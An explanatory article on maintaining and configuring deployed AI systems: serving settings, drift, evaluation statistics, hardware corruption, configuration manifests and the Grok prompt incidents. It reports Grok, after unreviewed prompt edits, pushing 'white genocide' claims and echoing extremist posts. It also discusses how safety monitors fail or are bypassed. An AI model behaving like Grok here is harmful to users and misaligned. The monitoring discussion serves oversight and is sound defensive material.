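# Maintenance and configuration management of deployed AI systems

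## The parts of a deployed AI system that need maintenance

Maintenance of a deployed AI system is the work of keeping it accurate after people have begun to rely on it. Configuration management is the part of that work that records which versions and settings are in use and controls who may change them. Both practices are old in aviation and ordinary software, but they fit AI systems a little awkwardly because the trained model, which gets most of the attention, is often the part that changes least. A large language model consists of its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and a program that uses them to produce text. The weights can stay unchanged for a year while the answers users receive under the model's name get better, worse or merely different.

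Those differences come from the serving configuration, which is everything, apart from the model's weights, that determines what users receive. Most organisations see little of it because they rent a model over an API (an interface through which one program calls another), and the model's developer or a cloud company runs the rest.

### One request, step by step

When a claims clerk types a question into an insurance firm's support tool built on a rented model, the request first reaches a router, software that picks which server will answer and sometimes which model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* (August 2025) described a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router between them, all under one product name. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as users switching models, and smaller versions of the models took over once a user reached a usage limit. Fortune (2025) reported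 that many users had assumed GPT-5 was one model. Routers also choose among servers running the same model. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company serves its Claude models through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, on three families of accelerator chips. Its routing is "sticky", meaning that a user's follow-up requests tend to reach the same server, so one user's experience can differ consistently from another's. The router's decision rule, the share of traffic that each pool of servers receives and the usage limits can all change while the product's public name stays the same.

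The next part is the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the software places ahead of the user's words. In the clerk's case, the insurance firm wrote it. In a developer's own apps, the developer writes it and may change it at any time. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company periodically updates the prompt in its apps and that these updates do not reach the API. Someone testing through the app is therefore examining a different system from someone testing through the API, even on the same day. Anthropic publishes one version of the prompt for current models, which applies to some chats with web search off. Other chats, including those with web search on, use unpublished versions.

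An input classifier, a smaller model that looks for dangerous or forbidden requests, then checks the text. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes checks on every request and on everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and search results, so a document the clerk didn't write can trigger the classifier. For some categories, a flagged request falls back to a less capable model, and in the apps a label names the model that answered. API customers have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns the web's ordinary success code and a field with the reason for stopping, so a program that checks only the code will treat a refusal as an answer. The settings that can change are the classifier's version, the score at which it acts and the fallback model.

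The request now reaches the inference software, which runs the weights on the accelerators and computes a probability for every possible next token. Even low-level settings, such as the number format, can affect the output. Anthropic's models compute these probabilities in a 16-bit format, but Google's chips work natively in 32 bits, and a default compiler flag lets the compiler convert some operations to 32 bits. As a result, two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token ran at different precision and disagreed, and the software sometimes dropped that token from consideration.

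Sampling turns the model's probabilities into a token. The temperature setting controls randomness. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, and at one it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Top-p sampling discards the least probable tokens and keeps those whose probabilities add up to a set total, typically 0.99 or 0.999 at Anthropic. Changing these settings alone can change a test score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a true/false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions between one third and one. At temperature one the model scores 67% on average. At temperature zero it correctly answers every question on which that chance is above one half, which is three quarters of them, so it scores 75%.

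If the answer requires a lookup, the model emits a tool call instead of finished text. The scaffold, the program around the model that lets it act as an agent, runs the tool and feeds the result back, and much of the path repeats. The list of tools, their descriptions, the cap on turns and the contents of the database behind a search can all change. The database may belong to a company that has no dealings with the model's developer.

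An output classifier can stop an answer before it begins or partway through. Anthropic responds to some flags by switching to the fallback model, but it outright blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. The company says it is retuning its classifiers to block fewer legitimate requests and that it considers account-level trust signals. The same request may therefore get a different result depending on when it is sent and from which account.

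Finally, the system writes a log. Changes to the logged fields, the retention period or the list of people with access do not alter the clerk's answer, but they affect whether anyone can later work out how it was produced. For example, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how monitors rerouted suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2, and notes that the API request log shows which model responded. Logs are often hard to use, though. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier to monitoring. Anthropic found that its privacy controls, which limit engineers' access to conversations, slowed its search for faults.

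### What has to stay accurate, and who maintains it

Three parts of a deployed AI system need maintenance: the serving configuration, the monitors and the evaluation harness. The serving configuration has to match what its operators believe it to be. Monitors are the classifiers, models or rules that score live activity and raise alerts, and their thresholds have to keep separating bad cases from harmless ones. The evaluation harness is the software that presents test tasks to a model, supplies tools and an environment, records the run and grades it. It has to keep measuring the same thing, and a fault in it is easy to overlook because the effect looks like a property of the model.

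Four parties typically share the work. The developer trains the model, the cloud host supplies machines and a platform, the deployer (here, the insurance firm) builds a product on top, and an outside evaluator tests the result for someone else's benefit. Contracts vary, and one company may fill several of these roles.

| | Developer | Cloud host | Deployer | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
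| Serving configuration | Weights, router, inference software, prompts in its own apps | Accelerators, network, platform layer | Own system prompt, tools, sampling settings, choice of model version | Notes the settings in force during a test |
| Monitors and thresholds | Safety classifiers on model traffic | Outage and abuse alerts | Checks for errors that matter in its own business | Tries to get bad cases past them |
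| Evaluation harness | Capability, safety and regression tests | Hardware and service tests | Tests built from its own users' failures | Independent harness and tasks |

Responsibilities are less clearly divided in practice than in the table. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants, who could not settle questions including "who is responsible for monitoring?" The report also cites earlier work which found that developers, hosts and providers each hold only part of the information that monitoring needs. For testing, NIST addressed its 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmarks to deployers, developers and third-party evaluators, but did not assign the work to any one of them. The deployer seems to be in the hardest position, because it answers to the customer for the result but controls the fewest of the settings that produce it.

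Ownership can be unclear inside a single company too. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company tried several arrangements before settling on one in which a dedicated team owns the core testing infrastructure, while product teams and subject experts contribute most of the tasks.

### Four kinds of drift

Drift is a gradual or unannounced departure of a system, its inputs or its measurements from the baseline. The baseline is the approved set of versions and settings against which an operator compares later ones. To separate the kinds of drift, call an input x, the right answer to it y, the served system f and the grader g. A measured score is the average of g(f(x), y) over many inputs, and any of the four can change.

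Changed inputs are a shift in x. Suppose the insurance firm opens its tool to policyholders, whose questions are shorter and vaguer than the clerks'. The system and the right answers haven't changed, but more of the questions are now of the kinds the system handles badly. A participant in the NIST workshops made a similar point about finding out whether a system's actual users are children, doctors or offices, since the stakes differ.

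The correct answer (y) can change even when the input (x) stays the same. If the firm shortens its deadline for claims from 90 days to 60, replies that give the old deadline become wrong. Anthropic's guide describes the same problem with research agents, where the correct answers change as the reference material changes. This kind of drift is hard to detect from traffic alone because the questions look the same. Someone has to supply new correct answers, which are often late, expensive or unavailable, according to work cited by Rao and colleagues.

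A configuration change is a shift in f. In September 2025 Anthropic replaced an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens with an exact one, because the approximate method had degraded some answers that summer. In a footnote, the company warned that the fix might treat tokens near the top-p cut-off slightly differently and that a few users might benefit from retuning top-p. A deployer who missed the footnote would not have known why their system had changed. Deployers can trace such a change afterwards only if they have a dated record of the settings.

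Measurement changes when the grader, g, or another part of the harness changes. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published computational results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others were impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less constrained scaffold, the same model scored 95%. The 53-point difference is not all measurement error, because changing the scaffold also changed part of the system under test, which is a good reason to change one thing at a time.

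### The statistics of alerts and pass rates

A monitor's detection rate is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the monitor's threshold raises both rates. Because harmless cases are usually much more common, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alerts than real ones. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 90 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so about one alert in twelve is real. Rates also differ between monitors at the same company. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, partly because the false-positive rates in those categories were its lowest as of September 2026.

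The usual tool for comparisons over time is the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. By convention, many analysts act when it falls below 0.05. At that threshold, a team that ran a daily comparison on a stable system could expect a false alarm about one day in twenty, or about 18 a year.

A p-value for a test score depends on the standard error, the typical distance between a measured average and the true one. When each task is simply passed or failed, a single result has variance p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, and averaging n independent tasks divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root:

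SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a 70% pass rate on 500 tasks is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true rate is plausibly anywhere from 66% to 74%. The difference between two such scores has a larger standard error because both scores are uncertain. It is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), here about 2.9 points, so the scores must differ by nearly 6 points before p falls below 0.05. A change that lowered the true pass rate by three points would usually go undetected.

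Maintainers can detect smaller differences between two versions of a system without adding test questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. A paired comparison, which compares the two versions question by question on the same test, removes much of the data noise because the same questions tend to be hard for both versions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the prediction noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang puts the gap needed for significance at 11 points without either method and at 2 to 4 points with both. Checking whether a system still performs as it did on a fixed list of tasks requires allowing only for prediction noise, but a claim about users' tasks in general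 has to allow for both.

The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, which they often are not. Miller recalculated the standard error for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Treating each passage as a cluster of related questions made the standard error three times as large as the simple formula's result. Such underestimates may be common. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, warns that one model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the published gap between two different models. An A/A test measures this variation by testing the same unchanged system twice, before any search for drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test, and cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are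 40 to 60% too small. If so, a reported standard error of 2 points should be between 3.3 and 5.

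## How software drift differs from mechanical wear

Maintenance schedules for machines are usually based on the assumption that parts weaken with use. Brake pads thin and metal cracks, and at some age it becomes cheaper to replace a part than to wait for it to fail. Most faults in a deployed AI system don't depend on age, so operators who copy a schedule from machinery will check the system at the wrong times. Hardware accelerators are a partial exception, because some start to compute wrong answers after months of use without reporting an error.

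### Hazard rates and age limits

The hazard rate of a part is its chance of failing in the next unit of time, given that it has survived so far. It differs from the share of all parts that fail at a given age, because it excludes parts that failed earlier. In one Boeing 737 engine model from the 1970s, 69.2% of engines survived to 1,000 hours, and 5.3% of the original group failed in the next 200. An engine that had reached 1,000 hours therefore had a 0.053/0.692, or 7.7%, chance of failing in the next 200 hours.

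Engineers often describe how the hazard changes with age t by the Weibull form:

h(t) = (b/s)(t/s)^(b−1)

Here s sets the time scale and b sets the shape. When b is above 1 the hazard rises with age, and when b is below 1 it falls, as it does when defective new parts fail early and sound ones remain. With b = 3 and s = 10,000 hours, the hazard is 3 failures per million hours at an age of 1,000 hours and 243 per million at 9,000. The hazard is 81 times as high because the age is 9 times as great and the exponent is 2, so replacing the older part reduces the risk. With b = 1 the hazard is constant at 1/s, or 100 per million hours, and replacing an old part with a new one does not reduce the risk.

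In 1978 Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines published a study of how aircraft components' failure rates changed with age. Only 6% had a pronounced wear-out age. Another 5% failed gradually more often as they aged, with no clear point at which to replace them. The remaining 89% had no wear-out zone, so an age limit could not make them more reliable. WBDG, a US guide to building design, quotes the study's conclusion that a policy based only on a maximum operating age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate", whatever the limit. The components that did wear out were mostly simple, such as tires and brake pads. Complex equipment can fail in many ways, so there is no particular age to plan for unless one type of failure dominates. Scheduled overhauls often made complex equipment less reliable, because failures were common just after the work.

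Even where the risk of failure did rise with age, an age limit could add a lot of work for little benefit. Cutting the limit on the 737 engine from 2,000 hours to 1,000 would have lowered the failure rate by only 12%, from 0.42 to 0.37 per 1,000 hours. Mechanics would have had to remove an engine every 838 hours on average instead of every 1,393.

Later data from another field show a similar pattern. Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* reports that most of the submarine components analysed showed no relationship between age and reliability. This result depends partly on the analysts' decision to ignore any trend so slight that a failure rate of 10% a year would take 33 years to reach 20%. That threshold seems reasonable for deciding on replacements, but the result does not prove that the components never aged.

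### Why unchanged software still fails

A program or a file of model weights is a string of bits, and running it does not wear them out the way braking wears down a brake pad. Storage faults can corrupt the file, but an operator can detect this by comparing its checksum (a short number computed from the file) with the original's, then restore an exact copy.

In *Software Aging* (1994), Parnas, a software engineer, described two ways in which software ages. He imagined a computer scientist objecting that a program that is correct today will still be correct in 100 years, and that one that is wrong in 100 years must have been wrong from the start. Parnas thought this objection was true but not really relevant.

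One cause of software aging is "lack of movement", in which owners fail to change a product as its users' needs change. Parnas's first program, from 1960, would still do its job perfectly if he could find a Bendix computer to run it on, but nobody would want to use it. An insurance firm's support tool that quotes an old claims deadline has aged in the same way, even though its weights, prompt and software have not changed.

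The other is "ignorant surgery", in which people change software without understanding its original design. Each change adds an exception that later maintainers have to know about, the documentation falls behind, and eventually nobody understands the product. Parnas mentions early cases in which each fix introduced, on average, more than one new error. System prompts look vulnerable to this, because people can easily add a sentence to fix one bad answer and then lose track of why it was added.

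Meir Lehman, who studied the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system, had reached similar conclusions in the 1970s. He proposed that a program people use in the real world becomes steadily less satisfactory unless its owners keep adapting it (the law of continuing change), and that these adaptations make the program more complex unless someone works to simplify it (the law of increasing complexity). Lehman's laws generalise from a modest number of large systems and give no rate of decline, so a maintainer cannot calculate an inspection interval from them. They clearly cover a customer support tool, but mostly exclude a library that multiplies matrices, because Lehman did not apply them to programs that a fixed specification fully defines.

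Unchanged software can also fail because it has been running for too long. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, traced the failure to a rounding error. The battery's clock kept time as a whole number of tenths of a second, which the computer converted to seconds in 24-bit registers to predict where a missile would next appear. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the converted time fell short by about a ten-millionth of a second per count, and the error grew the longer the system ran.

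| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the radar's search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the radar was looking in the wrong place. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The designers had expected batteries to move often and operate for only a few hours at one location, but in the Gulf the Army generally kept them in fixed positions. Turning a battery off and on took 60 to 90 seconds and set its clock back to zero, so an instruction to restart every few hours would probably have been enough. The Army had the information it needed to give that instruction. On 11 February it received Israeli data that showed a 20% shift in the search area after 8 hours. By 16 February its engineers had released corrected software, but they did not calculate how long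 a battery could run before it lost its target. A message to users on 21 February warned of "very long run times" but gave no number, because officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day late.

Restarting also clears other accumulated state, such as memory a program has failed to release. Parnas treated unreleased memory as a separate problem from aging because it is much easier to cure. Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), in *Software rejuvenation*, proposed stopping the program in an orderly way on a schedule, preferably when the server is least busy, and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state. A long calculation restarts from a saved checkpoint. They described the method's use in AT&T systems, including one that collected billing data, and derived the conditions that make planned restarts worthwhile.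 Dohi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, extended their model to find the schedule with the lowest expected cost per unit of time.

A planned restart works as an age limit, with age counted from the last restart. If the risk of failure does not rise with running time, planned restarts only add downtime. Restarts also leave the underlying fault in place, along with anything the program saves and reloads, such as an agent's stored memory.

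### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety (the engineering of protective control systems), distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. A random hardware failure results from physical degradation. Nobody can predict when a particular device will fail, but engineers can measure the average rate across many devices. A systematic failure results from a fault in the design, manufacture, operation or documentation, and continues until someone corrects that fault. The standard classifies software failures as systematic.

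Systematic failures can look random because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably, and language models add further randomness by sampling their tokens. If an engineer can hold the input, settings, random seed and running state constant, a systematic failure will recur on every healthy machine of the same type. The Patriot error was systematic in this sense, because any other battery with the same software would have had the same clock error after the same number of hours.

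The distinction matters because spare machines protect mainly against random failures. If two servers are each down 1% of the time, independently of each other, both are down at once only 0.01% of the time. But all servers running the same faulty release will mishandle the same requests. For the same reason, a second copy of a safety classifier adds almost no protection against attacks that get past the first. The compiler fault that made Anthropic's software drop likely tokens was also systematic, so replacing the chips with new ones of the same design would not have fixed it.

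### Silent data corruption in processors and accelerators

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware computes a wrong result without raising an error. Meta (2025) reports about one such fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips like those caused by cosmic rays, and attributes the increase to denser silicon in accelerators. Meta does not say over what period it counted, so the figure is not a hazard rate. Meta also says that a device may start failing its checks only after months of use, and calls this wear-out.

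More precise figures come from training, in which thousands of accelerators work on one job for weeks. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common accelerators.) There were 18 incidents, involving 13 faulty GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs.

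Other companies' figures are similar in magnitude. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that such events could affect its training every one to two weeks. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) cites six interruptions in 54 days that Meta attributed to silent corruption, or one every nine days. These figures agree more closely than one would expect, since the companies used different chips, cluster sizes and detection methods. At ByteDance, only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure, so a count of failed jobs would have missed most of them.

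The evidence that the hazard rises with age is weaker. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment had caught 25% of the faults. Another 25% appeared within the first two months of service, 10% within six months, and 40% around one year. Once a GPU started to make errors, its error rate typically increased. The vendor's analysis suggested that repeated heavy computation gradually alters the circuits' electrical resistance.

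Zheng and colleagues conclude that the GPUs degrade with use rather than leave the factory defective. That may be right, but 40% of 23 is only about nine GPUs, and calculating a hazard rate also requires the number of healthy GPUs in service at each age, which they do not give. Lei and colleagues' results at the same company partly conflict with this conclusion. They found 13 incidents in the first half of their monitoring and 5 in the second, as engineers removed the faulty devices. If the whole fleet had been wearing out steadily, removing 13 GPUs should not have made so much difference. Both results fit the explanation in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* that the GPUs have latent defects that cause errors only under certain conditions or after enough stress. On this evidence, a GPU can go bad at any point in its first year, but no replacement age has been established.

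Faulty GPUs are hard to find because most of them usually compute correctly. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. One GPU made errors in 32-bit arithmetic on its general-purpose cores but passed at 64 bits. Its matrix units passed in every format tested. The faulty GPUs' temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked the same as those of healthy ones. Synthetic stress tests missed more than 60% of the faulty GPUs.

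In Lei and colleagues' comparison, the vendor's diagnostics caught only two of eight faulty machines, whereas earlier work had put the detection rate of such tests at about 70%. Lei and colleagues attribute the gap to the stress tests that all eight machines had passed before entering service. A test detects a smaller share of faulty machines when similar tests have already cleared them.

ByteDance's engineers often spent days or weeks looking for a software bug before they suspected the hardware. Zheng and colleagues' diagnostic system reruns the same work on a healthy GPU and compares the outputs bit by bit. A mismatch indicates a hardware fault, and if both outputs are wrong in the same way, the cause is probably software. The comparison requires deterministic software, which produces identical results from identical inputs. Making training deterministic changed the time per training step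 by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. However, a software bug can also cause a mismatch. In Lei and colleagues' deployment, which uses a similar comparison, one alarm came from a bug that wrote data outside its allotted memory.

A restart can also hide a hardware fault. Lei and colleagues rebooted a GPU that diagnostics had flagged for a memory fault, and it then passed every offline test. The fault returned a month later. The reboot had cleared the symptoms but not the physical defect, so passing a test right after a restart is weak evidence that a GPU is sound.

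Fewer published studies measure corruption during serving than during training, though its consequences are more direct. *TrainSDC* notes that some errors fade as training continues while others leave lasting damage. An error in an answer that has already reached a user cannot fade in this way. According to Meta, corruption during serving can affect thousands of users and bypass privacy or integrity policies.

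Meta therefore tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, while machines are out of service for other maintenance. It also runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside live work, and these cover the fleet in days. The shorter tests can slow the live work, but Meta (2022) judged the two approaches equally important and recommended both. A third method looks for suspicious patterns in software errors on particular processor cores, and Meta says it outperforms the testing methods by 41%. A firm that rents its model cannot run these checks on the host's hardware and has to ask the host which checks it runs.

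### When to replace, recheck and inspect

The right trigger for maintenance depends on when the risk rises, and only one of the causes below depends on the equipment's age.

| Cause of failure | When the risk rises | Effect of an identical replacement | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware wear | With age or use | Removes the worn part | Replace by age if the hazard clearly rises; otherwise test regularly |
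| Accumulated run-time state | With time since the last restart | Same as a restart | Restart on a schedule and correct the underlying fault |
| Faulty change | As soon as the change takes effect | None | Recheck after every change |
| Changed inputs or correct answers | When users or facts change | None | Compare with current cases and update |
| Hidden failure in a safeguard | At any time, unnoticed | Helps only if the fault is physical | Inspect periodically |

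Testing on a fixed schedule is a poor way to catch faulty changes. If a firm tests its support tool on the first of each month and edits the system prompt on the second, a mistake can stay in service for four weeks. Testing straight after the edit takes the same effort and would find the mistake that day. Like an overhaul, an update can also introduce early failures into a system that was working well, which is a reason to avoid updates that serve no purpose. But avoiding updates altogether isn't safe either, for the reasons Parnas gives in his account of neglect.

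Periodic inspection is most useful for hidden failures, which are faults in a protective device that show only when someone needs or tests it. In an AI system, the fault might be a routing change that bypasses a safety classifier, an alert that goes to a former employee's mailbox, or a fallback model that no longer loads. An empty alert queue can mean either that there was nothing to report or that the monitor has stopped working.

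If such faults arise at a steady rate of r per day and someone inspects every T days, a fault lasts T/2 days on average before the inspector finds it. The safeguard is therefore out of action for about rT/2 of the time. With four faults a year and an inspection every 30 days, that is about 16%.

More frequent inspections reduce this share but cost more. Let each inspection cost c, and let each undetected fault cause damage of d a day. For a safeguard, d is the number of dangerous cases that arrive each day multiplied by the average cost of letting one through. Inspections cost c/T a day. Faults arise r times a day and each causes damage of d for T/2 days, so the total daily cost is

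C(T) = c/T + rdT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + rd/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(rd))

Suppose an inspection costs $2,000, faults arise four times a year, and each causes damage of $10,000 a day. The rate and the damage must use the same unit of time, so r is 4/365, or about 0.011 faults a day. The best interval between inspections is √(4,000/109.6), or about 6 days. At that interval, inspections and faults each cost about $331 a day, for a total of $662. Monthly inspections would raise the total to about $1,710 a day.

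The estimates do not have to be very accurate, which helps because few organisations can estimate d reliably. Because of the square root, an estimate of d that is four times too high only halves the interval, and inspecting twice or half as often as the ideal raises the total cost by just 25%.

More importantly, the formula assumes that faults arise at a constant rate and rarely enough that two seldom occur in the same interval, that only an inspection reveals them, and that damage accumulates evenly. The last assumption is wrong for a safeguard whose main purpose is to prevent one very large loss. For such a safeguard, it makes more sense to choose the largest acceptable value of rT/2 and work backwards to T. Faults that arrive with changes do not arise at a constant rate, so r should include only those that appear between changes.

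The formula also assumes that an inspection finds every fault, that repair is immediate, and that neither causes new faults. If an inspection detects a fault with probability q, and each inspection is an independent attempt, a fault lasts T(1/q − 1/2) days on average and the best interval becomes

T = √(c/(rd(1/q − 1/2)))

The vendor's diagnostics had a detection rate of 25% on ByteDance's eight machines. At that rate, the interval in the example falls from 6 days to 2.3. But repeated tests are often not independent. A stress test that never uses the number format in which a GPU makes errors will pass that GPU every time, so running it more often only adds cost. The money would be better spent on a different test, preferably one that replays real work.

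## Recording the configuration and controlling who changes it

Rechecking a system after every change works only if someone knows about the change. Configuration management is meant to provide that knowledge. Engineers usually divide it into four functions: identifying the parts to track, controlling changes to them, recording their status, and auditing the records.

### The four functions as procedures

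Identification means choosing the configuration items, the parts whose versions someone records and whose changes need approval. A workable rule is to include anything that can change on its own and could alter what users receive. Each item gets a unique version and a named owner, and the approved set of versions becomes the baseline. If an item is too broad, changes within it can go unrecorded. Suppose the insurance firm lists its system prompt as one item, but its software builds the prompt from a template and a set of tool descriptions. An engineer could then rewrite a tool description without creating a new version of the prompt. Dividing the system into items that are too narrow creates so much paperwork that people start to avoid it.

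Change control begins with a written request that gives the exact difference from the baseline, the reason for it, the expected effect and how to undo it. Someone other than the author reviews the request, the team runs its tests, and the item's owner approves or rejects the change. The deployment software should then block any version without a recorded approval, because a written rule cannot stop an employee who has direct access to the live system. In an emergency, an on-call engineer can reasonably restore an earlier baseline alone, since it has already passed review, but should need a second person for anything new. The team also has to mark baselines that have known security faults, or a hurried engineer may restore one.

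Recording status means keeping a dated history of which version of each item was live, on which servers, and who approved it. If a policyholder complains about an answer from 10:32 on 14 August, the firm should be able to find the configuration that produced it. The log entry for each request also needs to include a configuration identifier, because two configurations run side by side while a change is spreading across servers, and the date and time alone may not be enough to tell which one produced the answer.

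An audit checks whether everything in these records is running and whether the system is running anything they omit.

### A sample manifest

A manifest is a file that lists the version of every configuration item in a baseline. The manifest below is for the insurance firm's support tool and uses made-up values. Several entries are hashes, which are checksums designed so that nobody can feasibly produce a different file with the same value.

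| Item | Sample entry | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash 7c1e…40 of the file the servers load | Developer or host |
| Tokenizer | Version 3.2, hash b90a…17 | Developer or host |
| Inference build and compiler flags | Build 2026.09.2, automatic precision changes off | Developer or host |
| Numeric precision | Weights in 8 bits, token probabilities in 32 bits | Developer or host |
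| Sampling defaults | Temperature 0.2, top-p 0.99 | Deployer |
| System prompt | Template hash 51fd…c8 | Deployer |
| Safety classifiers | Input version 14, acts at 0.82; output version 9, acts at 0.90 | Developer |
| Routing rules | Rule set 31, flagged requests go to the fallback model | Developer |
| Tools | Policy search 5.1, index of 1 September; claims lookup 2.4, read-only | Deployer |
| Approving evaluation | Run 0918-03, harness 6.0, test set 12, passed 463 of 500 tasks | Deployer |

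The hash of the weights should come from the file the servers load, because hosts often convert weights to a smaller number format to save memory (quantization), and a hash of the developer's original file would not reveal that change. The tokenizer splits text into tokens, the word fragments a model processes. If its version does not match the weights, the model receives sequences unlike those it learned from. Compiler flags belong in the manifest because they can cause faults like Anthropic's dropped tokens.

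A prompt's hash shows whether two prompts are identical but not how they differ, so the firm should store the text as well. If the software inserts the date or the customer's name into the prompt, the hash will change with those values, so it is better to hash the template and log the inserted values separately. The firm should record a classifier's version and threshold in one entry, since a score of 0.82 may not mean the same in version 14 as in version 13.

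The firm uses the evaluation run to approve the set of versions as a whole. Nine items with two candidate versions each make 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations, which is more than anyone will test. Changing any entry creates a new manifest, which needs either its own evaluation run or a written reason for skipping it. Hashing the manifest itself gives a short identifier to log with every request.

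A firm that rents its model can fill in only about half of these entries. It should write "not disclosed" in the others, with the date it asked and the model identifier that the API returned, because a blank could mean that nobody asked.

### Why small edits have wide effects

Programmers try to divide software into parts so that they can change one without affecting the rest. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that such separation is impossible in machine learning, because a model mixes all its inputs together. If the typical values of one input shift, the importance of every other input may change. They named this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and said it also applies to learning settings, sampling methods and the choice of data.

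Correcting an error in one system can cause errors in another. If the signal a system sends to a model has always been slightly too high, the model will have learned to compensate. An engineer who then fixes the signal without telling anyone makes the model's output wrong. Sculley and colleagues suggested keeping a frozen, versioned copy of such a signal until someone has tested its replacement, although the copy may go stale and costs money to maintain.

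They also described configuration debt, the growing cost of settings that nobody manages properly. In a mature system, lines of configuration can far outnumber lines of ordinary code, yet they found that researchers and engineers often treated configuration as an afterthought. In their examples, one input was logged incorrectly for a few days in September, another doesn't exist before 7 October, and a third is unavailable in the live system. They recommended that engineers be able to specify a new configuration as a small change from the last one and easily see the difference. They said software should make mistakes hard, check basic facts automatically and detect unused settings, and that every configuration should go through code review and be stored in a repository.

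The paper draws on its authors' experience and reports no experiment, so "everything" is best read as a warning about what might change. Much of the paper also concerns models that engineers retrain as new data arrives. A deployed language model's weights usually stay fixed, but the model processes all of its instructions together, so a line about tone can affect answers on any subject.

### Approval rights and the Grok prompts

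In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publicly explained three incidents involving Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. All three involved a few lines of instructions.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reversed the change after users complained. Babuschkin said the system was working as it should, because users could see the prompt. That is a fair defence of xAI's openness at the time, but a reviewer should have caught the edit before it went live.

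After the second change, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an unauthorized edit to the prompt and said that whoever made it had circumvented the company's code review. It promised to publish its prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. xAI did not say who made the edit or how it got past review.

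In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to upstream code at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had restored deprecated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. Engineers used ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions and testing what remains, and traced the behaviour to a few lines. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. None of the lines mentions Hitler or Jews, but xAI said they led Grok to echo extremist posts in the same thread and sometimes to ignore its core values for the sake of engagement.

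Deleting old instructions and old code is safer than leaving them inactive, because either can affect the system unexpectedly. Sculley and colleagues cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

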